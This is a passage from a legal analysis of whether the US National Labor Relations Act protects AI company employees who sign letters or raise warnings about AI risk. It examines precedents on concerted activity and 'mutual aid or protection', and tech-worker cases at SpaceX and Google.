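3. The speaker protested or complained, and didn't merely ask how the decision would work.
4. The complaint was about the effect on the workforce or part of it, and not only on the speaker.
5. The meeting was the employees' first chance to respond, so the speaker couldn't have discussed the decision with them beforehand.

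In *Miller Plastic Products, Inc. and Ronald Vincer* (2023), the NLRB in turn overruled *Alstate*. Vincer worked at a plastics factory in Pennsylvania. At an all-hands meeting on March 16, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he told managers that the factory lacked proper precautions and that "we shouldn't be working". Several colleagues also questioned whether the factory was an essential business that could stay open. A week later he stopped the chief operating officer and asked about the rules for returning to work after exposure to the virus and whether the factory should be open at all. The company fired him the next day.

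All four Board members agreed that Vincer's conduct was concerted, even under *Alstate*. Three of them overruled *Alstate* and returned to weighing all the circumstances. They pointed out that a question is often an indirect way to criticize a policy, and that an employee may prefer to confront the employer in front of colleagues before talking to those colleagues privately. They also counted Vincer's one-on-one conversation as concerted because it was a "logical outgrowth" of what he had said at the meeting. The fourth member, Kaplan, would have kept *Alstate*. He argued that a group complaint must arise from earlier group action, and that what colleagues do afterwards can't show what the speaker intended. The majority replied that later events can be evidence of what the speaker intended.

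The company appealed, and in *Miller Plastic Products Inc v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025), the Third Circuit agreed that Vincer had acted concertedly. The court adopted the *Meyers* definition on its own reading of the Act, which matters because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. It saw no firm requirement that employees coordinate before raising a concern, or even that colleagues be present. But a complaint needs something that gives it a group character, and an audience of colleagues isn't enough by itself. The court still vacated the Board's order and sent the case back, because the Board hadn't dealt properly with evidence that the company would have fired Vincer anyway for talking and using his phone.

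In its last footnote, the Third Circuit declined to decide whether the Board had been right to overrule *Alstate*, because the judges thought that *Alstate*, read as a list of relevant facts, could be reconciled with *Meyers*. Ambrozaitis and Devlin therefore go too far in *Third Circuit Affirms NLRB's Totality of the Evidence Test* when they say the court affirmed the overruling.

The looser approach may not last. In August 2026 the General Counsel, Carey, listed *Miller Plastic* among the precedents she intends to ask the Board to revisit. The same item included the rule on outbursts, which the new majority has since overturned. A return to *Alstate* would mostly hurt people who speak up without having talked to colleagues first, because the *Alstate* majority accepted that a single employee's complaint is concerted if there is evidence that the workforce had already been discussing it.

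### Five warnings from an AI lab

**A jointly signed letter** clearly counts as group action, even with only two signers, because the employees have acted "with" each other. The disputes about lone speakers don't apply, and bringing back *Alstate* would not change that. It doesn't matter who wrote the letter, how many colleagues refused to sign, or whether the company changed anything in response. The signers still have to show that their purpose was mutual aid or protection, a separate requirement that is much harder to meet for a letter about AI risk.

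**An anonymous co-signer** has acted with the others just as much as the named signers have, but a violation is harder to prove. Under *Meyers*, the employer violates the Act only if it knew that the activity was concerted and fired the employee because of it. A company that doesn't know who "Anonymous" is can't have fired them for signing. If it finds out, perhaps from a document's edit history, the co-signer is in the same position as a named signer. Anonymity can also cause trouble for the only named signer on a letter. The General Counsel has to prove that the activity was concerted, so if the company denies that the other signers exist, at least one of them may have to come forward, or someone may have to produce the messages in which they agreed to sign.

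**A draft circulated on internal chat** is usually concerted too. A researcher who posts a draft and asks who would sign it is preparing for group action, even if nobody answers. The Third Circuit reasoned that an employer could otherwise get rid of a "troublesome" employee before colleagues had heard the concern. A colleague who replies with edits has joined in.

But the wording of the message matters. A long post that calls the leadership reckless but doesn't suggest that anyone do anything looks more like Keeler's conversations. The Board held in *Whittaker* (1988) that a call to group action need not be explicit, but an explicit one is far easier to prove. Sending a message to many people doesn't by itself make it group action, as the Apple developer's defeat shows.

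**A solo safety memo to the company's board of directors** is hard to classify as group action. Suppose a researcher concludes that the company's tests for dangerous capabilities are inadequate, writes to the directors without telling anyone, and loses her job. She addressed people with power over the company and asked nothing of her colleagues, so she wasn't trying to start group action. If she had discussed the problem with nobody, her position is much like Ramirez's. Even if half of her team privately agreed with her, that wouldn't help, because the National Labor Relations Board held in *Meyers* that employees who individually have the same worry are not thereby acting in concert. She may do better under a whistleblower law such as California's SB 53, since those laws generally protect employees who act alone.

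Fairly small differences in the facts could change the answer. If the team had complained about the tests at a meeting and the memo repeated those complaints, the memo would look like a group complaint or the logical outgrowth of one. If a colleague had planned to write a similar memo but left it to her, *Walter Brucker* would help her case. It would also help if she had sent the draft to two teammates and asked them to back her up with the directors, even if both refused. These facts need to date from before the memo, or at least from the same time. If colleagues support her after the firing, that shows they care about the issue, but the *Miller Plastic* majority would treat it only as evidence about her earlier intentions, and Kaplan would not count it at all.

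**A resignation post** is even harder to count as group action. Someone who quits and says on X that the company is racing toward disaster has made an individual decision and announced it to the public. The nearest precedent is probably *Ontario Knife* (1980), in which an employee walked off the job alone to protest a work assignment. A federal appeals court held that the walkout was not concerted, because there was no evidence that colleagues had joined or approved it, or that the employee intended it to lead to group action. In *Washington Aluminum*, by contrast, the machinists had discussed walking out and left together.

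A resignation post could still qualify if the author urges colleagues to sign a petition or refuse certain work, or if several people agree to resign over the same demand. It could also qualify as the continuation of an earlier group effort, for example if a researcher joined five colleagues in asking for independent testing, then resigned and published the reasons when the company refused. The NLRB has accepted that an individual's act can be remote in time and place from the group action it belongs to, though at some point the connection becomes too weak. Even if the post qualifies, the protection would be of little practical use unless the company fired the author during their notice period or retaliated in some other way.

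## Whether AI risk counts as a workplace concern

"Mutual aid or protection" is probably the hardest requirement for a letter about AI risk to meet, because most signers are worried about the public and not about their own situation as employees. The courts and the Board have let employees campaign over subjects well outside their workplace, but employees who spoke up only for other people's safety have usually lost.

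### The newsletter at the paper plant

The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). Eastex made paper products in Silsbee, Texas, where a union represented about 800 production workers. In 1974 the union's officers wanted workers to hand out a four-part newsletter at the plant, outside working time and away from the production areas. The company had no objection to two parts, which promoted the union, but it refused to allow the newsletter because of the other two, which were political. One urged workers to write to their legislators to keep Texas's "right-to-work" law out of a new state constitution. That law bars contracts that require every worker to join the union. The other political part criticized President Nixon for vetoing an increase in the federal minimum wage from $1.60 to $2.00 an hour, and told readers to register to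 vote so that they could "defeat our enemies and elect our friends".

In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the company argued that Section 7 covers only disputes with one's own employer over something that employer can change. Seven of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected this. Justice Powell wrote that employees keep their protection when they try to "improve their lot as employees" through channels outside their relationship with the employer. They may lobby legislators, go to agencies and courts, and support another company's employees. So AI company staff who sign a letter don't lose protection just because they ask Congress for a law or seek something no single lab could grant. Addressing the public doesn't disqualify them either, since the Board treats going to the media the same way.

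The minimum wage part is especially useful to AI staff because it was only loosely linked to the workers' own jobs. Eastex already paid them more than the proposed minimum. The Board still found a link, reasoning that a higher minimum tends to raise the wages that unions negotiate above it, and that workers who support others may get support in their own disputes. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Board was entitled to reason this way.

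But Powell also assumed that the link to employees' interests could become "so attenuated" that the clause no longer covered the activity. He left the Board to decide case by case where that point was. In a footnote, he added that some speech might be too purely political or too remote from "the concerns of employees as employees" to qualify. He cited a 1975 case in which the Board had denied protection to a political leaflet at Ford, even though any election may eventually affect working conditions, so a possible eventual effect on jobs is not enough.

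Powell's opinion relied heavily on the Board's discretion. Now that courts need not defer to the Board's reading of the Act, a court reviewing a case about a letter on AI risk might decide for itself how remote a concern can be from employees' jobs before the Act no longer protects it.

### The overheated nursing home

The precedent most damaging to staff who warn about AI risk is probably the NLRB's decision in *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc. d/b/a Waters of Orchard Park* (2004). In July 2002, the older part of a nursing home near Buffalo, New York, became extremely hot because it had no central air conditioning. By the afternoon of July 4, four residents had gone to the hospital in four days, and others were lethargic and taking off their clothes. Carol Gunnersen, a licensed practical nurse, dialed the state health department's Patient Care Hotline and passed the phone to Kathleen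 Reed, a nursing assistant. Reed pretended to be a resident's relative and reported that several residents were dehydrated, the staff had no water and she was very hot herself. The home fired Reed and suspended Gunnersen, who never returned to work.

An administrative law judge ruled for the two women, but the Board reversed the ruling by three votes to two. All five members agreed that the women had acted together. The majority held that they had acted for the residents and not for themselves, and relied on earlier decisions in which the Board had held that the mutual aid clause does not cover quality of care or patient welfare. It commended the women and suggested that a state whistleblower law might help them.

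The case was less clear-cut than this suggests, because Reed's message did mention the staff's lack of water, and a supervisor had refused to let her go home that afternoon when she felt sick. The majority gave these facts little weight because Reed could have complained as an employee but chose to pose as a relative, and because she called a line meant for patient care. Gunnersen had also testified that the call "wasn't for working conditions".

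The dissenters replied that caring for the residents was the women's job, and that the heat changed how they had to do it, since managers had told staff to make the residents drink more. They also thought the majority had confused the women's motive with the purpose of the call. The majority answered that testimony about motive would not defeat a claim if the objective facts showed an effort to protect working conditions, but that here the facts were consistent with the testimony.

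One member of the majority, Ronald Meisburg, wrote separately that the Act is "not a general whistleblowers' statute". He called patients' well-being the "product" of a health-care facility. He argued that factory workers may care a lot about the goods they make, but that the nature of those goods is not a condition of their employment. An AI company would surely quote this passage, since a language model is much more literally a product than a patient's health is. The Board does not appear to have overruled the decision.

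### Patient safety as a staffing problem

Other health-care workers have won cases after complaining about conditions that affected both their patients and their own work. At Misericordia Hospital in New York, nurses told an accreditation commission that the hospital had too few staff for its patients, and the hospital fired one of the nurses. The Board ruled for the nurse in 1979, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. In *Parr Lance Ambulance Service* (1982), a driver and an emergency medical technician also won after they refused to take out an ambulance that lacked required equipment. The technician's certification was at risk if the crew couldn't give proper care, and patients could have sued the crew.

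The NLRB majority in *Orchard Park* accepted both decisions but distinguished them from its own case, because the hospital nurses had complained about their own staffing levels and the ambulance crew about the tools they used at work. The majority added that Reed and Gunnersen could have been protected if they had said that their own thirst made them unable to look after residents.

However, a federal appeals court took a broader view when it upheld the ambulance decision in 1983. It reasoned that a health-care employee who talks only about patients is still protected if the situation relates to a working condition. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Orchard Park*, where the heat affected both staff and residents.

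An AI safety team's worry could fall on either side of this line, depending on how the team words it. "This model could help someone build a biological weapon" is about the product, while "Four of us have six days to do tests that need ten people and a month" is about staffing and workload, even if the team mentions biological weapons in the next sentence.

### The direct-link test

In 2006, thousands of workers took time off to attend rallies against a proposed immigration law, and some employers disciplined them. Meisburg was the NLRB's General Counsel by 2008, four years after *Orchard Park*. In *Guideline Memorandum Concerning Unfair Labor Practice Charges Involving Political Advocacy*, Meisburg (2008) told the regional offices to look in such cases for "a direct nexus" between the specific issue that employees were campaigning about and a "specifically identified employment concern"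 of theirs.

Meisburg drew the test from earlier Board decisions. The clearest comparison comes from a 2007 case about school bus drivers who wrote to the school district when a new contractor was taking over their routes. The Act protected drivers who worried that the contractor wouldn't maintain their working conditions, but not those who raised general concerns about student safety. In a 2005 case, engineers on a casino boat asked the Coast Guard to make their employer hire only engineers with unlimited licenses. They won because they wanted to keep wages up and protect their own safety, even though the passengers would presumably have been safer too.

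The test is broader than it may sound. In Meisburg's view, the immigration rallies met it. Many observers had predicted that the law's penalties would make employers afraid to hire even legal immigrants, so the workers could reasonably believe that the law threatened their jobs. They didn't have to prove the prediction right. Regional offices were also to check whether employees were responding to a specific proposal, because more general advocacy tends to have a weaker link to employment. A letter supporting a particular bill on AI company staff would therefore have a stronger case than a general statement about the future of humanity.

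Employees also need evidence linking their warning to workplace concerns. The D.C. Circuit once refused to enforce a Board order that protected a union organizer's testimony to a city board about a non-union contractor, because it found too little evidence connecting the testimony to employees' concerns. Any employer that loses before the Board can seek review in that court.

Meisburg's memo did not bind the Board, but it told the regions to send these cases to the Division of Advice, whose lawyers were still applying his test in September 2020, according to Fisher Phillips' *Labor Board Instructs Employers That Non-Work Political Activity Isn’t Protected* (2020). The agency's lawyers would probably apply the test, or something like it, to a charge about an AI letter before any judge saw the case.

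### Helping people the Act doesn't cover

Signers could instead argue that helping the public is itself a form of mutual aid. The best recent authority for this is the NLRB's decision in *American Federation for Children, Inc* (2023). Sarah Raybon worked for a school-choice nonprofit. A former colleague of hers, Gaby Ascencio, had lost her permission to work in the United States, and the nonprofit was sponsoring her so that it could rehire her. Raybon came to believe that a new manager would block this, and asked colleagues to help Ascencio. She also called the manager a racist, and soon lost her job.

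The Board held that Raybon had acted for mutual aid or protection. It found that Ascencio was an employee under the Act because she was applying for a job, and that alone would have decided the point. But three of the four members added that the result would have been the same if she weren't an employee. They overruled *Amnesty International*, a 2019 decision in which the Board had denied protection to employees who sought pay for unpaid interns. The Board sent the question of whether Raybon's firing was illegal back to the judge.

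The majority relied on a 1942 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about chocolate company workers who had published a resolution against their employer's efforts to undermine a dairy farmers' cooperative. The farmers were not employees of anyone, but the workers might win their favor by helping them. Hand compared this to a strike in support of one aggrieved colleague, in which each striker can expect help if they later have a grievance of their own. The Board had applied the same idea in 1968 to General Electric employees who collected money for farm workers.

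Employees may act on behalf of almost anyone, as long as the action could also benefit the employees themselves. The NLRB described two ways this can happen: the action can directly improve their own working conditions, or it can make the people they help more likely to support them later. The agency's announcement, *Board Restores Protections for Employees Who Advocate for Nonemployees*, includes the same condition, that the advocacy "can benefit the statutory employees".

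This could cover AI engineers who speak up for the contractors who label their data, or for artists whose work their company uses, since both groups could plausibly help the engineers in return. It's much harder to apply to humanity as a whole. The dairy farmers were an organized group that dealt with the chocolate company, whereas the general public has no obvious way to reciprocate, and people not yet born have none. Counting public sympathy as reciprocation would make any popular cause qualify, since sympathy can help workers in any dispute.

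The NLRB also repeated that the test is objective, so employees' motives don't matter. Testifying that they signed a letter to save lives would not by itself defeat a researcher's case, though the letter or the events around it must still show some link to the signers' work. The Board did not reconsider other decisions on the outer limits of mutual aid, although the General Counsel at the time had asked it to. The fourth member, Kaplan, thought the Board did not need to overrule *Amnesty International* to reach its result, and the Board's new majority may favor that view.

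### Black Lives Matter on an apron

The most recent major dispute about social causes at work began at a Home Depot store in New Brighton, Minnesota. Caro Linda Bo, whom the Board's decision calls Antonio Morales, wrote "BLM" on the required orange apron. Over the following months, Bo and several colleagues complained to managers about a co-worker's racist behavior. In February 2021, somebody twice vandalized a Black History Month display in the break room. Bo drafted an email asking for a storewide discussion about racism, had a colleague review it, and sent it to a manager. Managers then told Bo to remove the letters because the dress code banned political messages unrelated to work. Bo refused and resigned.

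An administrative law judge dismissed the case. He considered the link between the slogan and working conditions at the store "extremely attenuated", and wrote that the message related to the workplace "only in the sense that workplaces are part of society". The NLRB disagreed by three votes to one in *Home Depot USA, Inc* (2024). The Board had long treated protest against racial discrimination at work as mutual aid. The majority reasoned that by February 2021 the letters had acquired a meaning in that store because of the complaints Bo and others were making, and that Bo's refusal to remove them was a logical outgrowth of those complaints. Kaplan, dissenting, thought that a reasonable person would connect the letters with police violence, since a Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd less than seven miles from the store.

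The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit vacated the Board's order in *Home Depot U.S.A., Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025). The judges called it a "difficult" question whether Section 7 covered Bo's message, and they left it open. They ruled for the company because, even if the Act did cover the message, "special circumstances" justified banning it from a uniform that customers see, at a store directly affected by the unrest after the murder. The decision therefore gives little guidance on what counts as mutual aid. It would also be a weak precedent against an open letter that employees write in their own time and publish on their own website, because the employer's interest in its uniform wouldn't apply.

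The Board reached a different result six months after its Home Depot ruling, in a case about Parkside Café, a bar in Birmingham, Alabama. Employees there had joined Black Lives Matter street protests, and the NLRB (2024) agreed with its judge that the evidence did not show they had done so for mutual aid or protection. The judge had found no connection between the protests and racial injustice at the café "or any other particular employer", according to Labor Relations Update's *When Protesting Is Not Protected* (2024). Another judge had ruled against Whole Foods workers who wore "Black Lives Matter" at work, finding no link between the slogan and their working conditions, according to JD Supra.

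The Board therefore considered the same slogan protected when it had become part of a dispute about one store, but not when it concerned society in general. AI staff could build a similar record. If a team has complained for months about managers cutting its testing time and then signs a public letter about reckless AI development, the letter looks like a continuation of that dispute. The same letter would look more like the Birmingham protest if its signers had never raised anything at work.

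### Danger to the staff themselves

People who fear an AI catastrophe presumably fear for their own lives and other people's. Safety is one of the most traditional subjects of workplace protest, and a danger to the public can also be a danger to workers. In *GHR Energy*, a 1989 case that Meisburg cited, the Act protected an employee who had testified to a U.S. Senate committee and a state agency about environmental safety laws. These laws presumably protected the neighbors too, but they directly affected employees who handled toxic materials. Signers of an AI letter could argue that extinction caused by AI would be the most serious possible workplace accident, and that nothing in the Act requires a hazard to be confined to the workplace.

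This argument sets no limit on what counts as a workplace concern. Human extinction would kill the signers whatever their jobs were. If that were enough, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and much of foreign policy would be workplace concerns for every employee in the country. A supermarket cashier could claim the Act's protection for a petition about arms control. The limit in *Eastex* would then exclude almost nothing, and the words "as employees" would have no effect. In *GHR Energy*, by contrast, the employees handled the toxic materials as part of their jobs.

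Lab staff can reply that, unlike the cashier, they work for the employer creating the risk and do the work that creates it. This distinction would limit protection to people who build advanced AI. But it doesn't fit *Orchard Park*, where the nursing home also had control over the danger and Reed and Gunnersen's job was to look after the residents.

A second possible limit comes from Julius Getman, a labor scholar whom the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Eastex*. In a 1967 article, he found it unconvincing to exclude a subject from mutual aid merely because the employer has no control over it, but he was more sympathetic to denying protection to strikes and other economic pressure in those cases. Under that approach, the law could protect a letter about AI risk more readily than a walkout. However, the Court quoted Getman in addition to its limit on remote subjects, so the letter still needs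 a link to the signers' employment.

The argument is much stronger for dangers that come with the job. Staff might work in a laboratory where the company checks the accuracy of its model's biology advice, have to read violent or abusive material all day, or work in a building that has received threats. A letter about any of these dangers would resemble the laborers' video about arsenic in the soil. The concern must still be shared. In an NLRB advice memo about a nurse who refused to work with shared isolation gowns in 2020, the agency's lawyers found neither group action nor mutual aid, although the nurse faced a real risk of infection.

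### Work that breaches professional standards

A researcher may believe that their manager is making them approve a model after far less testing than careful people in their field would accept. The conditions under which professionals have to exercise their judgment are arguably among their most important working conditions. The dissenters in *Orchard Park* relied on the Misericordia case for this point. In that case, the hospital had made it a condition of a nurse's job that she follow a professional code, which required her to improve standards of care.

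Cynthia Estlund, a labor law professor, went further in a 1992 article that the NLRB dissenters quoted. She argued that the Act should protect employees who express shared concerns about the quality of what they produce and how their work affects the world. She based this on what work means to people. Many professionals, she argued, have ethical duties that outweigh loyalty to an employer, and some lower-paid workers choose their jobs to do good. Employees may also believe that public criticism serves the company's long-term interests, and therefore their own. If the Board adopted Estlund's view, most AI warnings by lab staff would probably be protected. But the dissenters wrote only that "one could argue" for it, and the majority did not accept even their narrower position.

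Meisburg's point about the product is the obvious answer to Estlund. Almost every disagreement about what a company makes could become a dispute about professional standards. Designers dislike ugly products and journalists dislike trivial stories, and a rule that covered all such complaints would turn a statute about employment into one about how companies run their business. Some of the facts that helped the health-care workers are also missing for AI researchers, who have no state license to lose and no single binding code like the one for nurses. Even a legal duty may not be enough. New York required staff at the nursing home to report mistreatment of patients, and the home had posted a notice about it, but the majority still found no link to working conditions.

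An AI company's own safety policy might fill part of this gap. Suppose the policy requires certain tests before release, and a manager tells the researcher responsible for certifying them to certify tests that never happened. In *Frances House*, a 1996 case that Meisburg listed among those the employees won, nursing staff wrote to a state health department about poor training, badly assigned work and having to falsify documents. A joint complaint by researchers about having to sign false test reports looks close to that case. A complaint that the policy is too weak does not look close to it, because it concerns what the company should do rather than what it makes its employees do.

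### Fear of reprisal

Staff may also ask for protection from punishment if they raise concerns. Rules on when a company can fire or discipline people, and on whether departing staff keep their stock, are terms of employment under almost any definition. A written promise not to retaliate is much like a union contract clause requiring good cause for dismissal. In a 1981 case, the Board also protected a petition by Union Carbide employees asking Congress and the President to investigate the company's use of government money against unions. The petition was linked to working conditions through the employees' own right to organize.

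The objection is that this reasoning can become circular. The dissenters in *Orchard Park* cited the women's punishment as evidence that their complaint was related to their employment, and the NLRB majority replied that this confused "conduct with penalty". Discipline almost always affects someone's job, so if that effect were enough to create a link, any speech would become protected once an employer punished it. A company could add that its staff want safety from reprisal only so they can talk about extinction, which the Act doesn't cover.

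The circularity disappears if the employees ask for a rule in advance. Reed and Gunnersen reported the heat and were punished afterwards, but they never asked the nursing home for a policy on reprisals. When employees ask for a general policy on discipline, as in the Right to Warn letter, their request concerns a condition of employment before anyone has lost a job. Why they want the policy shouldn't matter much, because the test is objective. Workers who ask for a day off don't have to show that they'll spend it on something related to work. Of the four arguments, this one seems the most likely to succeed for people whose main concern is catastrophic risk.

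But that protection may not cover everything in the same letter. The judge in *Eastex* had said, as a fallback, that the newsletter as a whole was protected even if its two political parts were not. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that including some protected material did not protect a significant amount of unprotected material. The U.S. Supreme Court expressly declined to decide the question. A company might therefore claim that it fired someone for the paragraphs about extinction and not for those about retaliation.

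### Job loss from automation

Engineers at AI companies are building systems that could do their own jobs, and job security is a common reason for workers to organize. In *Kaiser Engineers* (1974), an engineer wrote to members of Congress on behalf of his colleagues to oppose a competitor's efforts to get resident visas for foreign engineers. The Board held that the Act protected him because the engineers feared for their job security, and it also gave weight to their concern for others in their profession. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, and the U.S. Supreme Court later cited it in *Eastex*. By the same reasoning, the Act very likely protects engineers who lobby against competition from software.

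The signers wouldn't need to prove that AI will replace them, given how Meisburg treated the predictions about the immigration bill. They could also speak up for workers elsewhere, such as translators or call center staff, since *Eastex* covers support for other companies' employees. Some of the signers might lose their jobs if AI development slowed, but that wouldn't necessarily hurt their case, because a protest doesn't have to be wise to be protected.

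An employer would answer that nearly every political question, including who wins the next election, eventually affects jobs, and that the Board found such an effect insufficient in the Ford case. By contrast, the engineer in *Kaiser* was responding to a specific effort by one competitor. In a letter that is otherwise about rogue AI, a sentence about unemployment might look as if a lawyer added it. A Board agent who reads the whole letter could decide that jobs are incidental to it, much as the *Orchard Park* majority treated Reed's remark about the lack of water for staff.

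This argument has the most direct support in precedent, but it suits many safety researchers poorly, because those who mainly fear extinction would have to write a letter that is substantially about employment. The letter would very probably count as mutual aid if it asked their company to share its plans for automating research jobs, retrain affected staff and delay replacing them. If it then explained that automating AI research could also make AI development harder for anyone to control, it would be raising the public danger as part of a dispute about jobs.

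## How earlier protests by technology workers fared

Technology workers have brought some of these arguments to the NLRB after protests over a chief executive's conduct, government contracts and climate policy. The agency's prosecutors took up several of the cases, but none of the four best-known disputes (one at SpaceX, two at Google and one at Amazon) has led to a Board decision on whether the Act protected the protest.

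### SpaceX and the letter about Elon Musk

In June 2022 a group of SpaceX employees circulated an open letter on the company's internal channels. The letter called Elon Musk's behavior "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment for us" and asked the company's leaders to distance themselves from his "personal brand", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Criticizing Elon Musk got SpaceX employees fired, complaint to NLRB says* (2022). It also urged SpaceX to reaffirm its workplace harassment policies, according to the law firm Proskauer.

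The next day SpaceX fired four people it had identified as authors, citing their part in "conceiving, writing, and distributing the Open Letter", as Santiago (2026) recounts in *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration*. Employers rarely name the protest itself as the reason for a firing. Over the following weeks SpaceX's HR department investigated other suspected authors, and the company fired four more people who admitted taking part. SpaceX later argued that it had fired all eight for breaking company policies.

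The eight engineers filed charges in November 2022, arguing that they had spoken up together about a culture of sexism and harassment that SpaceX had failed to address. This is a much easier case than one about AI risk, because harassment by colleagues is plainly a working condition. The engineers also connected Musk's Twitter posts to their own workplace by alleging, in a separate lawsuit, that co-workers had made harassing comments that "mimicked Musk's posts", according to Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026).

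An NLRB regional director issued a complaint over the firings on January 3, 2024. It also alleged that SpaceX had interrogated and spied on workers, restricted them from distributing the letter and threatened to fire people for acting together, according to the Los Angeles Times. SpaceX sued the NLRB the next day, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, paused the agency's hearing on the complaint.

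SpaceX's second argument, which ended the case, was that it was a transportation company under the Railway Labor Act and therefore outside the NLRA. Jennifer Abruzzo, then General Counsel, rejected this, and in March 2024 the NLRB refused to dismiss the case before a hearing had established the facts. President Trump fired Abruzzo in January 2025. That April, the acting General Counsel joined SpaceX in asking the Fifth Circuit to let the NLRB refer the question to the National Mediation Board, which administers the Railway Labor Act.

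The National Mediation Board sided with SpaceX on January 14, 2026. The Railway Labor Act covers any "common carrier by air", meaning roughly a company that offers to carry people or goods by air for whoever will pay. In *53 NMB No. 8* (2026), the board's general counsel reasoned that a rocket is a carrier by air because it has to pass through the airspace that airliners use. The engineers had objected that SpaceX picks its customers. The general counsel answered that SpaceX advertises launches on its website, invites inquiries by email and uses standard contracts, and that a carrier may serve a small and wealthy clientele. The general counsel also found that SpaceX was covered on a second basis, because it takes letters and packages to astronauts under its contracts with NASA.

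The NLRB regional director then dismissed the charges for lack of jurisdiction on February 6, 2026. In June the Fifth Circuit dismissed SpaceX's appeal in the constitutional suit, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (2026). After more than three years, nobody had ruled on whether the Act protected the employees' letter. The 2024 complaint is still evidence that the prosecutors who issued it thought the Act did, but it is not precedent.

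The engineers can still pursue their lawsuit under California law. They had signed agreements to take disputes to private arbitration, but a 2021 federal law lets workers who allege sexual harassment go to court anyway. On November 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled 2–1 that this law keeps their whole case in court, including the retaliation claims. Researchers fired over a letter about AI risk could not use that law unless they also had a sexual harassment claim.

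### What this means for SpaceX's AI staff

SpaceX absorbed xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *xAI told staff to stop mingling with Cursor employees*. In May, Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and that its products would come from "SpaceXAI", according to China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). A researcher who worked on Grok in 2025, when xAI had no transport business, may now work for an employer that the NLRB treats as an airline.

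It is unsettled whether these staff have lost the protection of the National Labor Relations Act. SpaceX could argue that they have, because the text of the Railway Labor Act covers anyone who "performs any work as an employee" of an air carrier. The dismissal letter also helps the company, since the regional director wrote that the NLRB lacks jurisdiction "over the Employer" without limiting this to particular jobs.

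But the National Mediation Board reached a narrower conclusion, which covered SpaceX "and its employees involved in space transportation operations". The engineers had cited a 1963 case in which the Ninth Circuit refused to treat every employee of an airline as covered by the Railway Labor Act. Pan American World Airways employed the workers in that case to maintain a nuclear research station, and the court called the relationship between their work and air transport "nonexistent". In a footnote, the board set the 1963 decision aside without rejecting it, because nobody had argued that the eight engineers' work was unrelated to transport.

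Someone who trains Grok could make that argument. The facts have also changed since the opinion, which predates the merger and described SpaceX as primarily a launch business that got the vast majority of its revenue from launches. An engineer who builds rocket guidance software would probably still fall under the Railway Labor Act, but a researcher who tests a chatbot for dangerous knowledge of chemistry has a good case for being covered by the NLRA.

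Getting anyone to hear the argument is harder. Bloomberg read the dismissal as a signal that the NLRB would avoid future cases against SpaceX. In December 2025, the agency had already dropped another case, about confidentiality and other terms in the company's severance and arbitration agreements. No court can review a General Counsel's refusal to prosecute, so AI staff at SpaceX would be unwise to count on the NLRB at present, even if they are right about the law. The Railway Labor Act is a poor substitute because it has no equivalent protection for workers who act together without a union.

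Workers may also have claims under state law or other federal statutes. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer sued in California state court, claiming the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

The jurisdiction ruling shouldn't affect staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, since those companies don't carry passengers or cargo.

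### Google and the border agency

In the summer of 2019 three Google software engineers, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, helped write a petition asking Google to promise not to work with US Customs and Border Protection or similar agencies. Engadget's *NLRB expands its Google complaint for alleged retaliatory dismissals* reports that about 1,500 employees signed it. The petition is one of the closest parallels to an AI warning, because the organizers mainly objected to what their employer's technology would do to other people. They also said they were acting for the many immigrants who worked at Google, which gave the petition at least some link to employment.

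Other employees were protesting about a more traditional issue, Google's hiring of IRI Consultants, a firm that advises companies on how to avoid unions. Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer, wrote a browser pop-up that appeared when colleagues visited the firm's website and told them they had a right to take part in "protected concerted activities". Laurence Berland helped with the pop-up. According to *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism* (Eidelson, 2021), he had also signed up for updates to certain colleagues' calendars to find out what part the consultants were playing in what he saw as censorship of criticism inside the company.

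Google fired all five in November and December 2019. It said they had violated its security policies, and accused some of them of systematically searching for other employees' work and distributing confidential information. They denied wrongdoing.

The NLRB's first complaint, in December 2020, covered only Spiers and Berland. It alleged that Google had enforced its security policy "selectively and disparately" against employees who engaged in protected activity, according to CBS News' *Google illegally fired two employees pushing for workplace rights, regulators say*. The agency dismissed the claims of Duke, Rivers and Waldman. Their attorney said lawyers at its Division of Advice had concluded that the Act did not protect the border-agency protest, according to Bloomberg's *Biden Labor Board Counsel Revives Google Illegal Firing Claims*.

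Five months later a new acting General Counsel, Peter Ohr, reversed that decision. He wrote that Google had "arguably violated" the law by firing the three, and the agency added them to the complaint in June 2021. Ohr had taken a broader view of mutual aid in a memo that March, arguing that the Act can protect some political and social justice advocacy. The facts of the firings were the same, but President Biden had replaced the Trump administration's General Counsel.

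The trial began in August 2021 and could have produced the first ruling on whether technology workers may protest about their employer's customers. A Google attorney argued that they have no such right, according to Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*. Berland had settled privately in July, and the others settled in March 2022, after the judge ordered Google to hand over about 1,500 documents on its work with consultants. The terms of the settlements are secret, except that none of the four got their job back. The NLRB's docket for the case, *Google, LLC and Alphabet Inc., a single employer*, shows that it closed and lists no decision on the merits.

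The workers' attorney called the result a victory. Spiers, who had spent two years on the case because she wanted her job back, was less sure. She told Vice "there is no real recourse" and concluded that Google could get rid of anyone if it was prepared to litigate.

The settlement also meant that no judge resolved a dispute over access to internal documents, an issue that could matter a great deal to AI staff. Duke, Rivers and Waldman had learned about Google's plans from internal documents, which they said any employee could read. Google said that such searches broke its "need to know" rules. Duke replied that the real issue was whether Google enforced a neutral-looking policy mainly against organizers.

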